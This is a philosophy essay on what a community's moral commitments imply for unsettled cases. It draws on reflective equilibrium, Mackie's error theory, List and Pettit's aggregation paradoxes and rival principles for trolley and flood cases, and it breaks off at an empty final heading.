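# Rival coherent systems built from one community's moral commitments

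## What it means for a community's commitments to imply an answer

A community's moral commitments are the moral claims its members accept. Some are judgments about a single case or a narrow kind of case, such as "this merchant cheated that customer." Others are general, such as "cheating is wrong." Judges, historians, anthropologists and ethics committees sometimes have to say what these commitments imply for a case the community has never settled. They can do this by looking for principles, which are general claims that yield verdicts on many cases, and checking the principles against the judgments people already accept. A verdict classes an act as required, permitted or forbidden. A system is a consistent set of principles together with the verdicts that follow from it.

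The same commitments can often support more than one system. Two careful people may each find principles that account for almost everything the community accepts, yet disagree about the next case. It is not obvious that one of them must have made a mistake. That depends on whether there is a fact about what the commitments imply, and on how much that fact settles.

### A community with three settled judgments

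The example from here on is an invented community whose members have thought about three cases and agree firmly about each.

- s1: Rioters hold five hostages and will kill them unless a judge has someone executed for a crime. The judge may not frame an innocent person to save the five.
- s2: A runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person and not the five.
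- s3: The same trolley is heading for five people and there is no side track. A bystander may not push a man off a bridge into its path, although his body would stop it.

In all three cases, one death would prevent five. The members permit it in one case and forbid it in the other two. Suppose also that they have never thought about floods. An engineer can open a gate that will divert floodwater from a house with five people in it to a house with one.

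### Three claims that sound alike

Someone might say any of the following about the engineer:

1. Opening the gate is wrong.
2. The community believes that opening the gate is wrong.
3. The community's commitments imply that opening the gate is wrong.

The opening sentence is a moral claim, and whoever makes it takes a side. The sentence about belief is a claim about what people think, which a survey could settle. Here it is false, because nobody has considered the matter. The sentence about implication is a claim about how what people accept relates to a verdict they may never have thought of.

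What a community's commitments imply can differ from what its members believe and from what is morally right. Suppose a community accepts that no official may punish someone they know to be innocent, but nobody has asked whether a tax inspector may fine a shopkeeper he knows to be innocent to calm an angry crowd. A survey would find no belief on the point, yet the commitments imply that the fine is wrong. An outsider can also accept that a community's commitments imply an answer and still reject that answer. The political philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), observed that a slave or caste society may apply its rules evenly and consistently. An outsider may find such a society's principles odious and still recognise that they play the role of justice there.

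Even someone who thinks there are no moral facts can accept claims about what a community's commitments imply. Moral error theory holds that moral claims presuppose objective moral facts and that there are none. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, splits the best-known version into the claim that moral judgments essentially presuppose an authority that binds people whatever they want, and the claim that nothing has such authority. If both are true, a plain assertion such as "theft is wrong" is false. Finlay accepts that nothing has this authority but denies that the truth of moral claims depends on it.

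Yet the Australian philosopher John Mackie, whose 1977 book *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* is the usual source for the theory, thought that many evaluations are plainly true or false. In a passage that Finlay quotes, Mackie wrote that "given any sufficiently determinate standards", it is an objective matter how well a specimen measures up to them. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker 2019) recounts his examples, which were the grading of apples and the prizes at sheepdog trials. Whether an apple meets the size and colour rules for the top grade is a matter of fact, even if somebody invented the grades last year for convenience.

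According to Finlay, Mackie accepted that the institution of morality supplies moral standards and that some actions satisfy them. Mackie rejected the idea that such standards give everyone a reason to act regardless of their desires. Similarly, a person who sees no reason to play chess can still correctly report that a rook may not move diagonally.

Mackie is usually read as an error theorist. Berker disagrees, arguing that Mackie denied that moral values are objective but never denied that they exist. *Not Just Errors* (Moberger 2017) and *Reinventing Ethics* (Ridge 2020) defend related readings. The point about standards holds on any of these readings.

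A thought experiment by the philosopher R. M. Hare shows how the moral claim differs from the other two. Hare imagined one world with objective values and another without them, in which people go on caring about exactly the same things. He saw no difference between the two worlds. Mackie, in *Extract 8* (reprinted online in 2017), replied that something backs up what people care about in the first world but not in the second, though he agreed that people could go on valuing things in the same way. A survey of the inhabitants would then give the same results in both worlds, and whatever follows from their commitments in one would follow in the other. Mackie also warned against treating agreement as objectivity. Even if everyone condemned pushing the man off the bridge, their agreement would not show that pushing him was objectively wrong.

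Whether the community's commitments imply an answer depends on whether they are "sufficiently determinate". An apple grader works from a list of rules, but the example community has only three judgments. If those judgments pick out one system, then for each case the system covers, it is true or false that the commitments imply a given verdict. If they allow two systems with opposite verdicts on the flood, then someone who measures the engineer's act "against the community's standard" has not yet said which standard they mean. Choosing the better of the two systems may also take a moral judgment, a worry familiar from Ronald Dworkin's philosophy of law, and an error theorist could not accept the outcome of that judgment as plain description.

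### Consistency, consequence and coherence

A sorting labels each case required, permitted or forbidden, where "permitted" means neither of the other two. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sortings of the three settled cases and the flood. A set of commitments is consistent if at least one sorting satisfies all of them. The commitments imply a verdict in the strict sense, making it a logical consequence of them, if every sorting that satisfies them all contains that verdict. These definitions don't require a sorting to match any moral facts, so an error theorist can use them, just as an atheist can work out what follows from a creed.

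The three judgments are consistent because they concern different cases. But they place only three of the four cases, which leaves three possible sortings: the engineer must open the gate, may open it, or must not open it. In the strict sense, then, s1, s2 and s3 imply nothing about the flood.

General commitments imply more because each covers many cases, but this also creates a risk of inconsistency. If members also accept that nobody may ever cause one death to prevent five, no sorting satisfies both that commitment and s2. Every verdict then follows from the commitments, because a counterexample would have to be a sorting that satisfies them all. Saying that the commitments imply something is therefore pointless until somebody decides what to give up.

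Whether a commitment implies an answer also depends on factual beliefs. A principle against punishing the innocent implies no verdict on a defendant without the belief that the defendant is innocent. In *Reflective equilibrium*, their introduction to a collection of papers, Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025) describe Manuel Cordes's argument that a judgment follows from a principle only in combination with beliefs about the case, so a change in factual belief can force a change of principle. The example is the double jeopardy principle in British law, which barred re-examining decided cases and gave way when DNA testing brought it into conflict with people's strongly held views.

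Anyone who states what a community's commitments imply therefore has to say whose factual beliefs they are adding to those commitments. A community might forbid poisoning without knowing that lead is poisonous. Its commitments then rule out its lead pipes if combined with correct beliefs about lead, but not if combined with its own.

Coherence requires more than consistency, which the earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as a weak requirement. In an acceptably coherent set, some beliefs must also support others or best explain them. Wibren van der Burg adds comprehensiveness, so that an account of very few cases does not rate well just because it is tidy.

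The three judgments are not coherent by this measure, because nothing on the list explains why the bystander may cause a death in s2 but not in s3. "Always save the greater number" would explain why the bystander may make the diversion in s2, but it conflicts with s1 and s3. "Never cause a death" accounts for s1 and s3 but conflicts with s2. A principle that accounted for all three would make the set coherent, and it would probably also imply an answer about the flood. However, more than one principle accounts for all three.

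When most people talk about the implications of a community's morality, they probably have a looser sense of "imply" in mind. In this sense, a community's commitments imply a verdict if the system that best orders those commitments yields it. The looser sense can give an answer about the flood where strict logic gives none, but it assumes that there is a single best system.

### Reflective equilibrium

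The standard account of how to look for such a system began in logic. In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what could justify the rules of inference people use. He answered that people change a rule when it licenses an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference when it breaks a rule they will not change (discussed in Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022, *Reflective Equilibrium*). A gambler who expects tails after a run of heads may give up that expectation after noticing that it conflicts with everything else they believe about chance. Goodman granted that the procedure is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

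Rawls brought the procedure into ethics in 1971 and named it reflective equilibrium, a term that covers both the method and the state in which it ends. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium*, the encyclopedia's current entry, that the starting points are considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that match these judgments and extend them. Where a principle and a judgment disagree, either may change, even if the judgment seemed fixed at the start. The process ends when the principles and judgments agree. Rawls's own theory added an imagined agreement among people ignorant of their own place in society. The principles of justice came from this agreement, and its terms could be adjusted too.

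Kauppinen and Hirvelä work through an invented case that shows how much the adjusting can decide. A woman called Oona holds five beliefs about economic justice:

- hard work deserves a reward;
- taxes should provide a good life for everyone;
- parentage should not affect anyone's chances;
- nobody should interfere with economic choices that harm no one;
- nobody should suffer poverty when there is enough for all.

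She also thinks the American economic system is unjust, but sets this judgment aside because it may come from envy or ignorance. She then compares two principles. Under one, a just distribution maximises total well-being. Under the other, everyone has fair access to social advantage and keeps what they deserve under rules that do the most for the least well-off.

The well-being principle fits three of the five beliefs. Oona could have a coherent system at once by giving up the other two, about reward and about interference. Her belief that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility gives her a reason to do so. But she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her metaphysics, so she takes the other principle and revises several beliefs to fit it. She now believes, for example, that taxes need only pay for education and healthcare. She could have built either system from the same starting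 list, and her choice depended on how firmly she held particular items on it. Someone with the same five beliefs and more confidence in determinism might well have chosen the well-being principle.

#### Narrow and wide

Rawls noticed that the method can have two different results, depending on what a person considers. If they consider only principles that roughly match their existing judgments, the result describes their sense of justice more or less as it is, with a few irregularities smoothed out. If they consider every principle to which their judgments might plausibly conform, along with all the relevant arguments, their outlook may change radically. Rawls later called these results narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. He thought moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, although it is doubtful whether anyone can reach it.

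In the example community, a narrow equilibrium would keep the three judgments and supply principles for them. To reach a wide equilibrium, the members would have to consider many other things, including an argument by Peter Singer that Knight reports. Singer holds that people recoil from pushing the man because humans evolved in conditions where that kind of violence was possible, whereas killing someone by switching a trolley became possible only recently, and that this difference has no moral importance. Members who found the argument convincing might drop s3.

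A statement about what a community's commitments imply is usually about narrow equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that narrow equilibrium may seem a descriptive method fit for "moral anthropology", and compares it with finding the grammar behind a speaker's sense of which sentences are well formed. Wide equilibrium concerns what the members would come to accept after a great deal of argument, which could be far from anything they accept now. Neither inquiry needs moral facts, but it would be an error to offer the answer to one as the answer to the other.

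For a time, Rawls treated reflective equilibrium as a way to describe people's moral views. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report that in a 1974 paper he proposed to set aside the problem of moral truth and investigate the moral conceptions that people hold, or would hold under suitable conditions. Knight quotes him calling the method "a kind of psychology". Most later writers have used it to justify moral beliefs instead. They have not agreed on a single version of the method. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give a schema that generates 256 variants, some of which apply to a group instead of an individual. Rawls applied it to individuals, and said that for the purposes of *A Theory of Justice* only the views of the reader and the author counted.

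#### Whether the result is unique

The choice between describing and justifying affects which objections matter. Richard Brandt complained, in words that Brun and colleagues quote, that the method amounts to "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This is a serious objection to a method of justification, but not to a description of what a community's commitments imply, because an accurate description of a prejudiced community should show its prejudice.

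Rawls asked whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone could reach it even if it is, but he did not answer these questions. He left open whether people's initial judgments, or the course of their reflection, affect where they end up, and called these matters "far beyond our reach". He assumed only that people's principles would be roughly the same or would divide along a few main lines, and he noted that a single person may be torn between opposing conceptions. Later work does not guarantee uniqueness. In computer simulations by Andreas Freivogel, which Brun and colleagues summarise, a single agent often but not always reached a unique result.

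Defenders of the method can accept this. Knight reports T. M. Scanlon's reply that two conflicting views might be equally justified, which would be a form of pluralism. That reply is much harder to accept for someone who has to say what a community's commitments imply about the flood. If one equilibrium permits opening the gate and another forbids it, we cannot say both that the commitments imply it is permitted and that they imply it is forbidden, unless we specify which equilibrium we mean in each case.

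Three questions about the example community therefore remain open. Is there a best system for its commitments, given that a system may match judgments well but do badly on simplicity? If there is, is there only one? And if several systems remain, do they differ in their verdicts or only in how they explain them? If every remaining system permitted the engineer to open the gate, the commitments would still imply that verdict, and the systems would differ only in the reasons for it. If the systems differed on whether the engineer may open the gate, the commitments would not support an unqualified statement of what they imply.

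## Settling whose judgments count as the community's

In the example community, everyone agrees about the three cases. Few real communities agree this much, so anyone describing their commitments must first turn many people's views into a single list. This means deciding whom to count, what to treat as evidence of a person's views, which judgments to leave out and how to combine the rest. Two observers who make these decisions differently can end up with different lists before either has looked for a principle.

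### Who belongs

Suppose the community is a valley's farmers, fishers and herders, in equal numbers, and the herders stay only for the summer. The herders count as members if membership depends on taking part in the valley's festivals and courts, but perhaps not if it depends on living there all year. The members' moral views may not settle which test to use, and the two tests can produce different majorities.

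A list of the strongest moral commitments will look different for the world than for one region. In the Moral Machine study, one of the largest surveys of moral preferences, Awad and colleagues showed people online a series of emergencies in which a driverless car has to hit one group or another, and collected over 40 million data points. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, report that people all over the world shared nine preferences, but their relative strength varied by region. In a cluster of mainly Asian countries, the preference for sparing the young was weaker than the preference for sparing people who obey the law. In a cluster centred on Central and South America, people favoured those of high social status almost as strongly as the young.

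The participants had volunteered, and many were men in their twenties and thirties. About 490,000 of them also answered questions about themselves. Awad and colleagues found that age, education, gender, income, politics and religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences. Partly for this reason, Savulescu and colleagues are reasonably confident that the preferences are global. The check works well for those six characteristics but cannot cover people who never take online surveys, who could be most of the members of a small rural community.

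Power inside a community can also make it hard to tell which commitments its members hold. The political philosopher Michael Walzer holds that moral argument appeals to the meanings a community shares. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects that shared meanings often come from factual error, self-interest, historical accident or brute strength, so appealing to them leaves moral theory unable to criticise. An observer who only wants to describe the valley can accept that limit. But if the farmers once forced the fishers to profess that fishers must give way to farmers, the observer has to decide whether the fishers hold that commitment or only repeat it.

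### Words, conduct and institutions

What people do often differs from what they say. In an example from Savulescu and colleagues, fewer than 45% of pregnant women surveyed say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since women who would never end a pregnancy have less reason to take the test. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that survey answers which clearly conflict with behaviour are a limited basis for policy.

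What people do can also mislead us about what they believe. In earlier work by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants wanted driverless cars to save the most lives. But on a scale up to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 50, and their willingness to buy one that would sacrifice them at 19. Perhaps these people do not believe that cars should save the most lives, or perhaps they believe it but are unwilling to live by it, like someone who thinks lying is wrong but lies to the tax collector. We could not tell which from sales figures. It would help to know whether people feel guilty about making this choice, make excuses for it or blame others who make it, because people who do so still treat it as a breach of something they accept.

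The choice of evidence could even affect s3, the judgment that the bystander may not push the man off the bridge. Savulescu and colleagues mention studies that used virtual reality or realistic decisions about sacrificing animals. These suggest that people are more willing to sacrifice some to save a greater number than their answers to hypothetical cases indicate.

*Normative Behaviourism* (2026), a chapter on method in political philosophy, defends conduct as the more reliable evidence of what matters to people. It relies especially on resistance to institutions, such as crime and insurrection. It considers the objection that nobody can tell what behaviour means to people without knowing what they think. This is a serious problem for anyone describing moral commitments, because a tax revolt may express the belief that taxation is unjust, or only the belief that the current collector is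 stealing. The observer needs the rebels' words to tell which, although their conduct can still reveal professed beliefs that nobody acts on.

Official codes can also differ from popular opinion. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry said that in an unavoidable accident a car may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, but participants in the Moral Machine study preferred to spare the young. The code is good evidence of what official bodies require, and the survey is good evidence of what people would choose. An observer who wants "the community's" commitment about age has to say which one they mean.

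### Which judgments to leave out

Rawls filtered people's moral judgments to find what he called considered judgments. People had to be informed, calm and disinterested, and he proposed discarding any judgments they made with hesitation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he aimed to keep the judgments most likely to show people's moral capacities "without distortion".

How much of this filter an observer can use depends on what counts as a distortion. A farmer who misunderstood the question, or answered in a rage, has probably not reported what he accepts, so an observer can set his answer aside without taking any moral view. Self-interest is harder to filter out. If the farmers think that whoever clears land owns it, they stand to gain from this belief, but it may be among their firmest and may govern how they treat each other. Leaving it out would make the description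 of what the farmers accept less accurate, even if it might give moral theory a fairer starting point.

Some philosophers would also exclude judgments that lack justification. Most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this exclusion because they think the process itself should determine what is justified. An error theorist has a further reason to reject it, since excluding unjustified judgments might leave no moral judgments to describe.

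The confidence test can decide which principle fits better. Knight imagines two principles, P and Q, that each yield judgments on the same ten cases. Someone accepts all ten of P's judgments, but with little confidence, while they accept one of Q's with complete confidence and have no confidence in the other nine. Under the test only the firm judgment counts, so Q fits better. Without the test, P does better in nine cases out of ten. If each weak judgment counts for some fraction of the firm one, ten weak judgments outweigh it once that fraction exceeds a tenth. The test sets the fraction at zero. Knight would drop the test and let the individual weigh everything in reflection. But a community has no single mind to do this weighing, so somebody has to choose the fraction for it.

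Few people who answer a questionnaire would meet Rawls's conditions, so Savulescu and colleagues propose screening the data. They would check that answers do not change with the order or wording of the questions, that participants understand the cases and have time to think, and that the sample reflects the whole population. These checks suit a description of the community's judgments because they remove answers shaped more by the questionnaire than by the person's own views.

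### Strength and silence

A list of yes and no answers omits how firmly members hold their judgments. Suppose 60 members weakly accept that strangers may fish in the lake, and 40 firmly deny it. Acceptance wins a head count, but if firm judgments count double, denial wins by 80 to 60. The answers do not determine how much more a firm judgment should count, and one person's "very sure" may be another's "fairly sure".

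The observer also needs to record when a member has no view. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) treat judgments as all or nothing, but they distinguish rejecting a claim from accepting its opposite. A member who has never thought about floods accepts neither that the engineer may open the gate nor that he may not. A survey with no "don't know" box would push her to choose one, and the observer would then record a commitment that the survey had created.

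### When majorities contradict each other

Even if everyone agrees on the boundary and every member has a complete and consistent set of views, those views may not combine into a consistent list. Suppose a weaver in the valley borrows money from a neighbour and dies with nothing. The members consider three claims:

- p: A debt still stands after the person who owed it has died.
- q: Children take on their parents' duties.
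- r: The weaver's daughter must repay the debt.

Everyone accepts that if the debt still stands and duties pass to children, she must repay. The farmers accept both conditions and conclude that she must repay. The herders think that the debt still stands but that duties do not pass to children. The fishers think that duties pass to children but that death cancels a debt.

| | p | q | if p and q, then r | r |
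|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Herders | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fishers | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each group's answers are consistent, but the majority answers, taken together, are not. Two observers can therefore count the same opinions correctly and still disagree about the community's commitments. One takes the majority view on the premises and concludes that the community is committed to the daughter repaying. The other takes the majority view on her case and reports the opposite.

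Voting on the premises is only one way to repair the list. The majority's answers become consistent if any one of them changes. Changing r gives the farmers' view, changing q gives the herders', and changing p gives the fishers'. Each change overrules one majority of two to one, while giving up the conditional would overrule everybody. The valley therefore has three consistent lists that are equally close to its majority opinions. If the summer herders do not count as members, the contradiction becomes a tie, because the farmers and fishers agree on q and split evenly on p and r.

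Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts. Kornhauser and Sager described three judges who must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but only one finds both. The legal literature calls this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it a discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions.

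In their more extreme workplace example, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, perhaps a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee denies a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each condition. If the group votes on the conditions, it commits itself to a sacrifice that every member rejects. So an observer who derives the community's list of judgments from majority views on premises may leave out even a unanimous judgment, like the one about the man on the bridge.

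### A general impossibility

Better counting would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved a theorem about any procedure that turns the judgments of two or more members into a collective list. The claims under judgment must include at least two logically independent ones, the claim that both are true, and its denial. The theorem sets these conditions on the procedure:

- *Universal domain.* It works for every possible combination of members' views, provided each member's own views are in order.
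- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference which member holds which views.
- *Systematicity.* The collective judgment on a claim depends only on which members accept that claim, and it depends on them in the same way for every claim.

The collective list must also be complete (it contains every claim or its denial), consistent (it never contains both), and deductively closed (it contains every claim under consideration that follows from the rest of the list). No procedure can meet all the requirements.

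The valley illustrates the proof. Two groups accept p, two accept q, and two deny that p and q are both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, claims with equal support get equal treatment, so the community must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that p and q are both true. Closure then requires it to accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

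Systematicity is the most questionable condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge. People often think that some claims matter more than others, or that some should depend on others.

### What it costs to escape

A community escapes both the theorem and the paradox if its members' views meet a condition called unidimensional alignment, as List (2002) shows in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. The condition is met if the members can be placed in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle agrees with the majority on every claim, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that member's. The valley does not meet the condition, because the fishers are alone in their view of p, the herders in their view of q and the farmers in their view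 of r. Each of the three groups would need its own end of the line, and there are only two. Discussion might bring the groups closer together, but the observer would then be describing new views.

A community could instead give up anonymity and let one person or body decide. The outcome will be consistent if the decider's judgments are, but it is little evidence of what everyone else believes unless they accept the arrangement.

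Giving up systematicity allows the members to vote on some claims, the premises, and derive the rest. Someone still has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" that would identify them. The herders and fishers might well be surer about the daughter's case than about any general claim about debts, and reason backwards from her case.

The community could also leave some questions open. If it considers k claims and accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, it will not contradict itself. In the valley there are four claims, so the threshold is three quarters. Fewer than a quarter of the members can reject any claim that passes, so four such groups of dissenters cannot make up the whole community. At least one member therefore accepts every claim that passes, and since that member is consistent, those claims are consistent too.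 But p, q and r have majorities of only two thirds for or against, so the community would be committed only to the conditional.

List and Pettit warn that most groups that waited for so much agreement would get nothing done. An observer is in a better position, because a description can have gaps where the members disagree. But Norman Daniels, a leading defender of reflective equilibrium, rejects admitting only widely shared moral judgments at the start. Baderin (2017) explains in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* that Daniels thinks this seeks consensus too early and loses possibilities that reflection might have developed.

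The last two ways out are to tolerate an inconsistent list or to accept claims without accepting what follows from them. Neither helps someone who wants to know what the commitments imply, because every claim follows from an inconsistent list, and a list that excludes its own consequences yields nothing about new cases.

### Reflective equilibrium for groups

Some philosophers have adapted reflective equilibrium for groups. In the version that Savulescu and colleagues call collective reflective equilibrium in practice, policymakers collect and screen data on public judgments, if possible using citizens' juries. They then compare each judgment with several moral theories and existing guidelines. The more of these a judgment agrees with, the stronger the case for basing policy on it. Rawls's method would also require adjusting the theories to fit the judgments, but policymakers leave the theories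 unchanged here because they are looking for an acceptable policy rather than a single theory.

Applied to driverless cars, the procedure discards the public preference for sparing women over men, because Kantian, contractualist and utilitarian theories all reject it. It keeps the preference for saving the greater number, which has utilitarian and contractualist support and is also very common. In a study of choices about scarce intensive care, 107 of 109 participants would save five people rather than one, and the other two would toss a coin. How to treat age and disability remains open, pending further deliberation and research.

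Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where theories disagree about a widespread judgment. They suggest that a policy that follows the judgment may be legitimate but only partly justified, and that theories could count for more when they capture public views better. This is reasonable for a policymaker but does not describe what the community accepts. The preference for sparing women belongs to the participants' moral outlook even if every philosopher rejects it. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that moral philosophers take seriously, but they also mention a version that uses principles the population already shares, which would suit an observer better.

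In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the method with referendums, which they think often produce coarse results that miss people's reasons. In the valley, a referendum on r would show that most members excuse the daughter, but not that the herders and fishers do so for incompatible reasons. A single answer from an AI model can hide disagreement among people in the same way.

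Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit developed a different method, public reflective equilibrium, which uses long interviews. For their book *Disadvantage*, they interviewed people who receive social services and people who provide them, and revised their theory in response to both the intuitions and the theories of the interviewees. De-Shalit has since suggested finding interviewees by walking through different parts of a city. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, notes that methods of this kind may not be representative or systematic.

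Baderin classifies such proposals by who supplies the principles and who supplies the judgments about cases. Wolff and de-Shalit take principles and judgments from both the public and the philosopher. David Miller takes principles from the public and judgments from the philosopher. Baderin prefers the reverse, because members of the public have no philosophical theory to which they might unconsciously fit their judgments. In the valley, someone who took only principles from the members would start with p and q, and would probably conclude that the daughter must repay. Someone who took only judgments about cases would start from the majority view that she need not repay, and look for principles to explain it.

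Public reflective equilibrium has no voting rule for interviewees who go on disagreeing. A reviewer in Times Higher Education doubted that the process would ever settle down, and researchers can also study this question by simulating several agents in search of a shared equilibrium. Wolff and de-Shalit may not need it to settle. In *Dynamic Public Reflective Equilibrium* (2026), they are chiefly searching for normative truth, and they use the interviews mainly to inspire philosophers with unfamiliar questions and arguments. Two interviewees who contradict each other can both do that. But a theory that philosophers produce this way is their own, and it would be a mistake to present it as what the interviewees' commitments imply.

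### A community's own rules

Members of the valley might reply that they already have a way of settling what they think. Perhaps they have always decided debts by general rules, without regard to the person involved. If they accept this custom, it is a fact that the custom requires the daughter to repay. The observer then does not have to choose a method of counting, and an error theorist can accept the report.

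The reply succeeds when the members accept a rule that covers the question. Many organisations come close to meeting this condition. List and Pettit mention committees that apply set criteria, trusts that follow written instructions, and companies whose directors keep policy consistent unless the shareholders revolt. But even a precise rule can leave a question open. The three judges had an exact legal test for liability, but it did not specify whether they should vote on the two issues or on the outcome.

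The result may also depend on which question comes up first. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to reduce taxes and in June to increase defence spending. When it considers cutting other spending in September, it has to uphold or revise those earlier votes. Suppose the valley decides everything by majority and treats each decision as binding. If it accepts p and then q, it must hold that the daughter has to repay. If her case comes first, the majority excuses her. The members may then accept p, but they have to reject q. So the same people with the same opinions can end up with different commitments depending on when the weaver died.

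Members can also disagree about the rule. If the farmers want debts decided by general rules and the fishers want each case decided on its own, the observer has to combine their judgments about rules, and the original problem returns. A further rule for choosing rules would help only if the members accepted it.

Even a rule that nobody disputes may not settle what the members believe. The herders and fishers could accept that the custom binds the daughter to repay and still think it gives the wrong answer. The valley's official position would then be that she must repay, while the majority judged that she need not. An observer could truthfully report either, as long as they did not present the official position as the majority's moral judgment.

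## Choosing among principles that fit the same judgments

Suppose the observer overcomes these difficulties and has one consistent list of judgments that everybody accepts. In the example community, the list is s1, s2 and s3: the judge may not frame an innocent person, the bystander may divert the trolley, and the bystander may not push the man off the bridge. The observer now looks for principles that yield all three judgments and cover new cases, such as the flood, and several different principles will do this.

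The same thing happens when someone draws a curve through points on a graph. The line y = x passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). So does the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three points. At x = 4 the line gives 4, but the curve gives 10 if c is 1, and −2 if c is −1. The three points are equally consistent with all of these predictions.

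Philosophers of science have long discussed underdetermination, in which observations leave a choice between theories. Baumann's *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* (2025) is a book-length study of the same problem in ethics. In its last chapter, *Looking Back and Ahead*, Baumann credits Franz Dietrich and Christian List with remarking on the parallel in 2017.

### Three principles for the trolley cases

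The philosopher Philippa Foot, who devised the original trolley problem, thought that killing one person is worse than letting five die. That accounts for s1 and s3 but conflicts with s2. As Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, pointed out, a bystander who diverts the trolley kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. Thomson considered two other ideas, which we can state as follows:

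- *The use principle.* You may cause one death to prevent several, unless you would be using the one person as a means.
- *The redirection principle.* You may make an existing threat fall on one person instead of several, but you may not save the several by creating a new threat.

To decide whether an agent is using someone, Thomson imagines that the person vanishes just before the agent acts. If the agent could still save the five, the agent is not using the person. The bystander in s2 could still save the five by diverting the trolley onto an empty side track. But the judge needs somebody to execute, and the bystander on the bridge needs a body to stop the trolley. The use principle therefore yields all three judgments.

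The redirection principle does not yet fit s3, because pushing the man off the bridge also makes the trolley threaten one person instead of five, so the principle seems to permit it. Thomson therefore adds that the means of redirecting the threat must not themselves infringe the one person's rights. Shoving a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unharmed, whereas steering a trolley onto a side track does not, since the bystander would have done the man there no wrong if the trolley had somehow missed him. With this clause the principle fits s3, and it also fits s1 even if we describe the judge as redirecting the rioters' anger, because framing someone infringes their rights. However, the clause works only if the community recognises a right not to be shoved, which is not among the three judgments.

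The use and redirection principles conflict in a case Thomson calls the loop variant. The side track curves back to the main line, so the diverted trolley would return and kill the five if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander needs the man there, so the use principle forbids the diversion. The redirection principle permits it, because the trolley already threatens the five and the bystander only steers it.

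The two principles also conflict in Foot's hospital case, but with their verdicts reversed. Doctors can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. The doctors do not need the sixth patient to save the five, so the use principle permits them to make the gas. The redirection principle forbids it because the fumes are a new threat.

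Both principles permit the engineer to open the floodgate. If they were the only candidates, the commitments would imply that verdict, at least in the looser sense. But Thomson also mentions the idea that track workers accept the risks of the job. Suppose the man on the side track is a track worker and the man on the bridge is a passer-by. Then the three judgments also fit an *accepted-risk principle*, under which you may cause one death to prevent several only if the person who dies has accepted the risk of dying this way. The person in the other house has accepted no such risk, so this principle forbids opening the gate.

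| | Use | Redirection | Accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: framing an innocent person | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| s2: diverting the trolley | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| s3: pushing the man | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Flood | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Loop | forbidden | permitted | permitted |
| Hospital | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |

Thomson rejects the appeal to accepted risk because she thinks the bystander may divert the trolley even if the people on the tracks are children, or were shoved out of helicopters. Her objection is good for anyone who shares her judgment about those cases. But the example community has never considered them, so its commitments do not yet rule the principle out.

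*Case Study 2* (2007), a handout for a Harvard course on philosophical method, lists several reasons to care about the trolley problem. One is that whatever principle explains the clear cases can settle similar, less clear cases. This works only if the clear cases support a single principle, or if all the principles they support give the same verdict in the unclear cases.

The observer could ask the members about Loop. Their answer would be a new judgment that their earlier commitments did not imply, and more than one principle would still fit their judgments. Thomson's principle seems to fit all seven cases that the handout introduces before her proposal. The handout then adds a case from Frances Kamm that may not fit. Five people are sitting on a turntable in the path of a trolley, and pushing the turntable out of the way will save them but crush a bystander. Many people think the push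 is permissible, although it saves the five by creating a new threat.

New judgments can also be unstable. Thomson thought that diverting the trolley in Loop was permissible, because an extra stretch of track could not make a major moral difference, but she noted that some people were uneasy about it. According to *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, she also changed her mind about the wider problem and came to think she had been wrong to reject Foot's solution, which conflicts with s2.

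### Rivals that agree about every case

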